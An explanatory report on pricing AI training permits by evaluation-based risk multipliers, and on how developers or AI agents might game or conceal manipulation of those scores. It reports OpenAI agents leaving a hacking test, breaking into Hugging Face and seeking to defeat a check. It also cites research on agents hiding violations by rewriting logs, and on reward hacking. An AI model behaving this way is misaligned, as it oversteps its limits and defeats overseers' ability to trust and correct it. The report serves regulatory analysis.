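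A private test can mislead if its questions shift towards a different skill. In the simulation, the private version of a medical test gave more credit for general reasoning, which developers had worked on heavily, and less for medical knowledge. Scores rose although the models were no better at medicine. A permit regulator should therefore check that a private biology test still measures biology. Dave and colleagues chose many of the numbers that produce this result, and they describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. The case for independent payment therefore rests much more on the evidence from Gujarat.

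### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before its release. Apollo points out that a model can cause serious harm inside the company long before then, and that much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to trouble. It also argues that evaluation awareness makes tests of the final checkpoint less reliable.

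Apollo's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught it.

The argument for embedding evaluators applies to permit tests too. An evaluator inside the company might see engineers tighten the token limit after a high score. An outsider with only the final score and settings would probably miss this. Apollo stands to gain work from embedding, but its reasoning is sound no matter which evaluator is embedded.

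In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". Anthropic has gone further so far. In October, it gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to internal tools on a par with that of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can demand cuts in narrow, agreed categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

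METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has set up three levels of access for evaluators. Those on the lowest level, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle level get more information and can publish without permission.

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of a model's architecture. Some of this would matter for permits. An evaluator estimating a model's training compute needs to know how many parameters the model uses for each token, which the company might class as architecture. Customer conversations would help show how well the safeguards work in practice.

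OpenAI announced its programme in November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce (which studies AI evaluations) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). Apollo is sending six people for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). But OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad.

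These terms fall well short of an employee's access. Apollo's team may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

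thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A permit regulator would find another gap. All four assignments concern how models behave, what happens inside them, or how well OpenAI monitors and tests their behaviour. None would produce a score for hacking or biology, the dangerous capabilities that a multiplier would most need to measure.

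### Does closeness breed dependence?

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff, use its computers and hope to return next year may become reluctant to embarrass it. METR and Apollo work inside a company at its invitation. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the state, and the bank can't end the arrangement. The evidence from bank supervision also favours keeping some distance between examiners and banks.

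The ties can also become commercial. Goodfire's work will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, which thezvi likens to contract work. thezvi also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of such a sale could influence an evaluator even if nobody mentioned it.

This objection applies more to letting the developer choose and pay embedded evaluators than to having them. A regulator could assign the evaluators, pay them from a common fund and move them between companies every year or two. It could also have people who have never worked at the developer repeat the most important tests. The drawback of rotation is that newcomers need months to learn a company's systems and may miss what an experienced colleague would notice.

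### Government testers and accredited auditors

Government testers are more independent of developers. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and their testers can be highly skilled. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that it at first thought attackers couldn't exploit. CAISI then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

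However, a government tester may depend on politicians. In June 2026, the US administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A minister who wants a national company to win could also press for a low multiplier, and secrecy would make this hard to detect.

A regulator could instead accredit private auditors, much as financial regulators supervise the firms that check company accounts. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out a detailed plan. Under this plan, government examiners would do all the auditing at first, because no healthy market of private auditors exists. If one developed, each company would eventually have two auditors for each type of risk, one that it picked and one that the government assigned.

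ARI would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer, rotate auditors and restrict job moves between auditors and developers. The government would still do some examinations itself and would investigate any large disagreement between two auditors. If a developer's chosen auditor gave a model a risk score of 50 and the assigned auditor gave it 60, the difference would be worth $35 million on the example run, and the regulator would know to examine those two evaluations. After many such comparisons, it could also see whether the auditors that developers choose consistently report less risk than assigned ones.

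This plan includes most of the Gujarat reforms, but developers would still choose half of the auditors in its final phase. ARI has also only proposed the plan, and for safety standards rather than permit prices.

| | Government testers | Accredited private auditors | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | As much as the law grants, or the developer offers | Set by the accreditation rules | Potentially the deepest, but now set by the developer |
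| Skill | Strong in security and classified subjects, with limited staff | Depends on a market that barely exists | Good knowledge of one company, and time to learn its systems |
| Independence | Strong from developers, weaker from politicians | Depends on who assigns and pays them | Weak if the developer invites them |
| Secrecy | Can handle classified material, but may publish nothing | Must keep competing clients' secrets apart | Developer can limit what they disclose |

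Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers need to protect their systems and evaluators need to protect their unpublished test questions. An evaluator who works on the developer's computers may find it difficult to keep the questions secret, since the developer could record everything on those computers. A secret biology test might therefore be safer with a government tester, while an evaluator embedded with the developer would be better placed to examine the training records.

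No single type of evaluator is best at everything. In the most convincing arrangement for a permit scheme, the regulator would assign and pay an evaluator to work inside the company, and government staff would repeat some of the tests elsewhere. This would be expensive, but a score that is ten points too low would also have serious consequences.

### What the law required by December 2026

The EU has the strongest powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, so the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. The Office can do this to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Under Article 101, a developer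 that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, more than the $350 million saving in the permit example.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Article 92 lets it investigate but doesn't require it to test every model. The Act doesn't generally require developers to hire outside evaluators either.

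Illinois has gone further on routine audits with SB 315, which requires them from 2028. Their value to a permit regulator would depend on details that mattered in Gujarat, such as who hires and pays the auditors. If each developer does both, Illinois will begin with the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and would have helped a developer defend itself if sued over harm caused by its model. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Under SB 53, the law that OpenAI denied breaking, the penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk is at most $1 million per violation. A company could save that much by lowering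 its risk score by less than a third of a point on the example run.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for government testing before release. As De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a group led by the National Security Agency had to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days. The government picks the testers, but developers don't have to participate. The order can't create new penalties by itself, although knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is already a crime.

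The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy accepts that some tests must be classified, but wants the government to publish what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last and how a developer can appeal. A permit multiplier would need at least the same disclosures, because a developer can't plan a training run or challenge a charge if it doesn't know which results raise the price.

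Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, each company should work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The company picks the evaluator and negotiates the evaluator's access. The accord is voluntary and has no penalty of its own for a false statement. It may have had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for its November programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

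None of these measures sets a price that varies with a test result. The certificate in SB 813 would have come closest, because it would have had financial value in court. A developer that chose its own certifier would therefore have had a reason to look for a lenient one, even without a permit market.

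## How could the permit rules make manipulation less worthwhile?

A developer that can hire a lenient certifier, or lower its score in some other way, will weigh what it saves against what it would lose if the regulator found out. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard condition in 1968. Cheating doesn't pay if

**chance of detection × total sanction > gain**

In the permit example, lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 saves the developer $350 million. If the regulator detects one case in ten, the total sanction must exceed $3.5 billion to make manipulation unprofitable on average. That total includes the $350 million the developer should have paid, so the additional penalty would have to exceed $3.15 billion.

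Detection here means finding enough proof to impose the sanction. A regulator might notice 40% of the scores that are too low but prove manipulation in only a quarter of those cases, which gives the 10% chance of detection. If the law didn't require proof of intent, the chance would rise to 40% and the required sanction would fall to $875 million, but developers whose testers had made honest mistakes would also have to pay it.

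The largest developers could probably pay a $3.5 billion fine. Volkswagen paid tens of billions of dollars over its diesel software and survived. A developer with only $1 billion can't lose more than that, so at a 10% chance of detection its expected loss is at most $100 million, well below the gain from manipulation. A regulator could threaten such a company with, for example, a year's ban on large training runs instead of a fine.

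It is harder to imagine a regulator imposing a sanction of $3.5 billion. The draft Great American AI Act provides for penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), so a developer would take nearly ten years to accumulate that much. The EU AI Act's fine of 3% of turnover would reach $3.5 billion only for a company with annual sales of about $117 billion. The antitrust fine that the EU imposed on Google in July 2026, mentioned alongside *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), was $1 billion, less than a third of the amount. Ministers would also hesitate to do severe damage to a domestic company over a disputed test score.

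Christoph proposes penalties that escalate with repeated offences. The first penalty would be small and therefore easier to impose, but a developer might train several models before it faced a large one.

### Better audits can lead to better hiding

The chance of detection also depends on what the developer does to avoid it. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an AI agent that can do a task as authorised or break the rules. If it breaks them, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding this, for example by rewriting the record of its commands. The agent's provider decides how often to audit it and how severe the sanctions are.

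In this model, stronger auditing deters some violations but makes the remaining ones better hidden, so the share of violators that the auditor catches can fall. Suppose a regulator audits 10% of tests and detects 80% of the manipulated ones it audits, so it catches 8% of cheats. It then doubles its audits to 20% of tests, but the developers that still cheat hide their work better, and audits detect only 30% of it. The regulator now catches 6% of cheats. If it judged its success by the number of cases it found, it might overestimate how much more honest developers had become.

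Their real example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Many of OpenAI's agents had already obtained the test answers by unauthorised means, but they expected a check on how they had got them. They went on attacking other systems and looked for ways to defeat the check, which OpenAI's grader didn't perform.

Gans and Holden's condition for deterrence can be written for the permit case as

**required audit rate = (gain − cost of hiding) ÷ (chance that an audit finds the violation despite the hiding × sanction)**

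and the regulator has to satisfy it for whichever way of cheating is hardest to deter. If hiding costs $10 million, an audit still finds the violation half the time and the sanction is $3.5 billion, the regulator must audit about 19% of tests. If an audit finds the violation only 5% of the time, the formula gives 194%, so even auditing every test would not be enough. And if the developer can erase the evidence completely for less than it gains, no sanction and no audit rate will deter everyone. The regulator then has to secure better evidence, reduce the gain, or make hiding more expensive.

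Rare audits with severe sanctions are also weak against a developer that can find out beforehand which tests the regulator will audit, because it can cheat on the others without being sanctioned. Gans and Holden show that the audit rate then can't go below a certain minimum, however large the sanction.

According to the paper, "the mechanisms also apply to people", and it builds partly on older theories of human offenders. Its warnings about hiding and erasure should therefore hold for companies, whose staff can delete training runs or move work to computers with poorer logs. The more encouraging half of the result is that rare audits can deter every AI agent if the evidence survives and the agent can't learn which cases the auditor will pick. This works because the company that trains an agent writes its objective and can make the sanction as large as it likes. The result is less useful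 to a regulator, which can't rewrite a developer's objectives and whose fines are limited by the developer's wealth and by the courts. It also comes from a theoretical working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

A permit regulator should protect the evidence before raising the fines. A developer that has committed to fingerprints of its checkpoints and a log of every test run would find it much harder to erase anything later.

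### How two failing models can pass together

Some rules leave an opening even when nobody hides anything. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, asked when a regulator that sees only a model's outputs can keep out every provider that breaks a requirement and still admit every provider that meets it. They proved that this is possible only if any random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. (The set of failing results must also include its own boundary, a technical condition.)

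Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 85% of dangerous hacking requests and 85% of dangerous biology requests. Model A refuses 99% of the hacking requests but only 80% of the biology ones, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. If the developer sends each request to A or B with equal probability, its service refuses 89.5% of each kind and passes, although neither model has improved. An attacker who repeats a request five times has a 97% chance of reaching the weaker model for that request at least once.

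The regulator can close this gap by also failing every result that a mixture of failing models could produce. In the example, a service's refusal rate would then have to average more than 92.5% across the two kinds of request. But a developer with a single model that refuses 90% of each kind would also fail, because its results look the same from outside as a mixture's. Checklists that require providers to pass every item usually have this problem.

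The result is a reason not to set a permit's risk multiplier by a model's worst score on several tests, though that might seem the cautious choice. A weighted average would remove the benefit of mixing models, but a developer could then offset poor biology safeguards with excellent safeguards against hacking. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can't see which models are behind a service. If developers had to declare each model and submit it separately, the regulator could keep the worst-score rule.

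### Floors, defaults and margins

The simplest way to reduce the gain is to set a minimum multiplier, much like the Basel output floor for banks. With a floor of 1.2, a developer that deserves 1.5 can save at most $150 million on the example run. The required sanction falls in proportion:

| Chance of detection | Sanction needed without a floor | Sanction needed with a floor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
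| 10% | $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 25% | $1.4 billion | $600 million |
| 50% | $700 million | $300 million |

A floor limits what developers can gain from any kind of manipulation, including kinds the regulator hasn't thought of. As in banking, its cost falls on the safest firms. A developer that deserves a multiplier of 0.8 pays $600 million instead of $400 million and saves nothing by improving its safeguards further. Developers that used to argue about test methods would also have a reason to lobby for a lower floor.

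A second rule would start every developer at the highest multiplier and lower it only if the developer provides strong evidence. This would remove the benefit of skipping a test, rushing it or running it badly, since a developer without that evidence would keep the highest multiplier. It would also put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model.

It is hard to decide what evidence is strong enough. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies AI agents whose users don't know their abilities and goals, and assumes that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. A developer that asks for a discount because its model can't do something is therefore offering the kind of evidence that is easiest to fake. The regulator should at least require test results at increasing token limits and after further training on correct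 examples. An honest developer might spend millions of dollars on such tests and still not convince the regulator, and a new company might not be able to afford them.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues suggest discouraging weak applications by charging providers a fee C to enter the market, where each can earn at most R if the evidence supports it. If a provider that should fail has at most a C/R chance of passing, it can't expect to recover its fee. They tried a version of this scheme on bird-image classifiers, with a fee of 15 and maximum earnings of 250, and the model that relied on misleading backgrounds failed to earn back its fee.

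A permit regulator could similarly charge for each application for a discount. If its tests wrongly approve 5% of dangerous models and the discount is worth $350 million, a fee of $17.5 million would cancel the expected gain from applying with a dangerous model. The fee would have to apply to every attempt, because otherwise a developer could apply 14 times and have about an even chance of at least one wrong approval. A fee that size would be a heavy burden on a small honest developer, so it should scale with the value of the discount.

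A third rule would base the multiplier on the upper end of the score's range of uncertainty. Suppose a small test gives a risk score of 60 with a standard error of six points. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 72, so the developer pays $42 million more than it would for a score of 60. Using four times as many tasks would halve the error and lower the upper end to about 66, saving the developer $21 million. The developer therefore gains from a larger test, as it would in the biology trial.

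The extra charge also falls on honest developers when the uncertainty comes from the science rather than their own testing. The interval covers only random error, so a developer could narrow it with hundreds of easy, repetitive tasks that would never reveal the model's best hacking, and end up with a precise score that is far too low.

### Correcting the bill later

Settlement would let the regulator correct a score that was too low, whatever the reason. The regulator would keep a sealed copy of the model, and testers would examine it again one and three years later. If they found more ability than the first test showed, the developer would owe the difference.

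But if the developer only has to pay what it already owed when it is caught, it loses nothing by cheating. Even with a 60% chance of detection, cheating would save it $140 million on average. Gans and Holden identify the same flaw in OpenAI's hacking tests, where the worst sanction the agents expected was disqualification. An agent could lose only its credit for the task, so breaking the rules was never worse than giving up. Settlement should therefore include interest on every underpayment and a penalty for developers that concealed something.

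A late bill is also no use if the developer has gone bankrupt or moved its assets to another company. The regulator could avoid this by charging every developer at 1.5 up front and refunding the excess after the later tests. For the example run, a developer that should be charged at 0.8 would have $350 million tied up. Borrowing that amount at 8% for two years would cost it about $58 million, unless the regulator pays interest.

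The regulator could demand permits instead of money, since money can't undo the extra training. A developer that used a false multiplier of 0.8 to train with about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP would have held permits for only 7.5 × 10^26 risk-weighted FLOP when it needed about 14.1 × 10^26. If it had to surrender permits for the missing 6.6 × 10^26, either from its next allocation or bought on the market, the industry's total over the two periods would be within the combined cap.

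The next round of permits is a useful sanction. The regulator could raise the next multiplier for a developer that manipulated an evaluation, or test its next model more thoroughly, without a long court case over fines. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) makes the general point that future permission is an incentive for AI agents, because it can depend on their conduct today. A developer that wants to train again next year has much more to lose than one that plans to leave the market.

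Settlement would create disputes. A developer might argue that the later score reflects tools that nobody had at the time, and sometimes this would be true. The fairest answer may be to charge the developer for the difference, but without a penalty if it followed its registered test methods. Developers would also try to influence the later tests, since these would determine the final bill. Reported incidents could be another reason to reopen a bill, but developers would be slower to report them if each one cost them money.

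Random repeat tests would make the correction happen sooner. Suppose the regulator has a second team retest a third of all models, and the team finds 60% of manipulations in the models it examines. The chance of detection is then 20%, and the required sanction on the example run is $1.75 billion. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the regulator could instead retest every model, which would cut the required sanction to about $583 million. It could then pick the tests at random instead of the models, and do so only after the developer had handed over a sealed copy of the model. This would also address Gans and Holden's worry that developers could learn the selection in advance.

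Repeat tests would also correct lucky scores, as well as scores distorted by an unsuitable harness if the second team chose its own. They would cause more delay for honest developers, who would have to trust another team with their weights. Because dishonest developers would have reason to train their models against the known methods of every approved team, the teams would need to change their methods regularly. The regulator could also hold the first evaluator responsible for a bad score. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the government revoke an evaluator's licence when its work doesn't hold up in practice, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for such independent verification.

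### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Developers will often find errors in their scores before anyone else does. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) compares this with product recalls, where a company may know about a defect that customers and regulators can't see. It quotes Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia, who fears that companies will hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically brings punishment.

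Suppose a developer discovers after its test that its model should have had a risk multiplier of 1.5 instead of 0.8. Reporting this would cost it $350 million. Keeping quiet, with a 10% chance of a $1.5 billion sanction, has an expected cost of only $150 million. To make reporting the better choice, the regulator would have to let the developer keep more than $200 million of the $350 million it saved. But then another developer could manipulate its score, confess a year later and keep the same amount.

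Gans and Holden conclude more generally that leniency can't achieve both deterrence and disclosure if they require different fines. In their model, a heavy sanction for continuing after the first violation can resolve the conflict, as long as continuing without leaving evidence is expensive enough. A permit regulator could waive penalties for a developer that reports an error within 30 days of finding it, while still collecting the underpayment, and impose much heavier penalties on one that stays silent longer. The developer's logs would have to record when it found the error. A developer could still avoid the heavier penalties by not looking for errors, so this would work only if developers also had to run certain checks.

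The regulator could instead pay developers a fixed reward for each weakness they report in the tests themselves. It could do this without waiving anyone's permit charges, and the reports would help it correct every developer's score. But developers would probably report the flaws that benefit their rivals and not the ones that benefit themselves.

Employees know about both. If staff reports raised the chance of detection from 10% to 30%, the required sanction in the example would fall from $3.5 billion to about $1.2 billion, or to $500 million with a floor of 1.2. Staff reports would also help most with proving what a developer intended, which is the hardest problem.

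Speaking out can cost an employee a lot of money. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them. Those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks the signatories feared weren't yet illegal.

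A permit scheme would partly solve this by making manipulation illegal. An engineer who saw colleagues training a model to fail a biology test could then report a violation. But an engineer who saw colleagues leave a faulty test harness unrepaired could report a violation only if the rules required the developer to disclose such faults.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

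Legal protection for whistleblowers is weak if they can't prove why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. A permit law could require the employer to prove that a dismissal soon after a report had another cause. Honest developers would then face some false accusations, and might hesitate to dismiss an employee who performed poorly but had filed a report. A dishonest developer could respond by letting fewer people see the whole testing process.

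### Three alternatives to the multiplier

All these rules try to protect a price that depends on what a model can do. A regulator could also remove that dependence. The table compares the options for the example run, using the earlier flat rate of 1.15:

| Scheme | Bill if the developer deserves 0.8 | Bill if it deserves 1.5 | Most it can save on permits with a false capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
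| Multiplier from 0.8 to 1.5 | $400 million | $750 million | $350 million |
| Multiplier with a floor of 1.2 | $600 million | $750 million | $150 million |
| Flat price | $575 million | $575 million | Nothing |
| Flat price, with evaluations triggering safeguards | $575 million | $575 million | Nothing, but it may avoid the cost of the safeguards |
| Multiplier based on security | Depends on its security | Depends on its security | Nothing |

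A flat price is simple, because the regulator would need little more than a count of compute to calculate the bill. Evaluation results would also be more useful for every other purpose, since they would no longer affect what developers pay. Developers could still cheat by understating their compute, but understating it by 6% would save only about $35 million on the example run. However, a flat price would not reward safety, and the cap would limit the amount of training regardless of how dangerous it is.

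The second alternative keeps the flat price and uses evaluations only to decide which safeguards a developer must have. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach without permits. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the act would base duties on what a system can do, and developers of the most capable models would have to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review.

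Requiring safeguards when a model scores high would protect directly against the danger the score reveals, and may cost the developer less than a higher risk multiplier. If the safeguards cost $30 million, a developer with a 10% chance of being caught manipulating the score would need to face a sanction of just over $300 million to be deterred, and regulators have shown they can impose sanctions that large. OpenAI's precautionary High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex is some evidence that developers rate their models more cautiously when the rating costs them little. Developers would still have a reason to keep scores just below each threshold, or to argue that a label requires less than it seems to. The most demanding safeguards, such as delaying a release, could also cost far more than $30 million.

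The third alternative would base the multiplier on security measures that inspectors can examine. A developer might pay less if it kept its weights on isolated machines, required two people to approve any copy, and withstood attempted break-ins by a hired team. The problem that Bergemann and colleagues describe would then work in the regulator's favor, because strong security is harder to fake than a lack of capability, which a model can fake by doing badly on tests. Good security also protects against theft, whatever the model's capabilities.

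Developers would still concentrate on whatever the inspectors checked. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt an older economic theory of employees with several tasks to prove that an AI agent that responds partly to its score and partly to the real goal will neglect whatever the score leaves out. Suppose a developer divides its security budget between inspected and uninspected measures that matter equally, and cares equally about the score and about real security. If the benefit of each kind grows with the square root of spending, then by their formula the developer spends 80% of the money on the inspected measures, when an even split would protect the model best. Break-in tests that don't follow a fixed list would reduce this distortion, but a well-guarded model can still help a paying customer with an attack.

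A capability-based multiplier rewards developers for making the model itself less dangerous, which is the best argument for keeping it. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million to remove dangerous biology material from its training data, which would lower the model's correct multiplier from 1.5 to 1.3. Under the capability-based multiplier, the developer would save $100 million on permits, so it would do the work. Under a flat price or a security multiplier, it would save nothing. Under the trigger system, it would gain only if the change took the model below a threshold.

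A capability-based multiplier could work with a sanction smaller than $3.5 billion. If the multiplier had a floor of 1.2 and every model were retested, a 50% chance of detection would reduce the sanction needed to $300 million, less than a third of the EU's fine on Google. Nobody has yet measured how often such tests would catch a developer that was trying to cheat.
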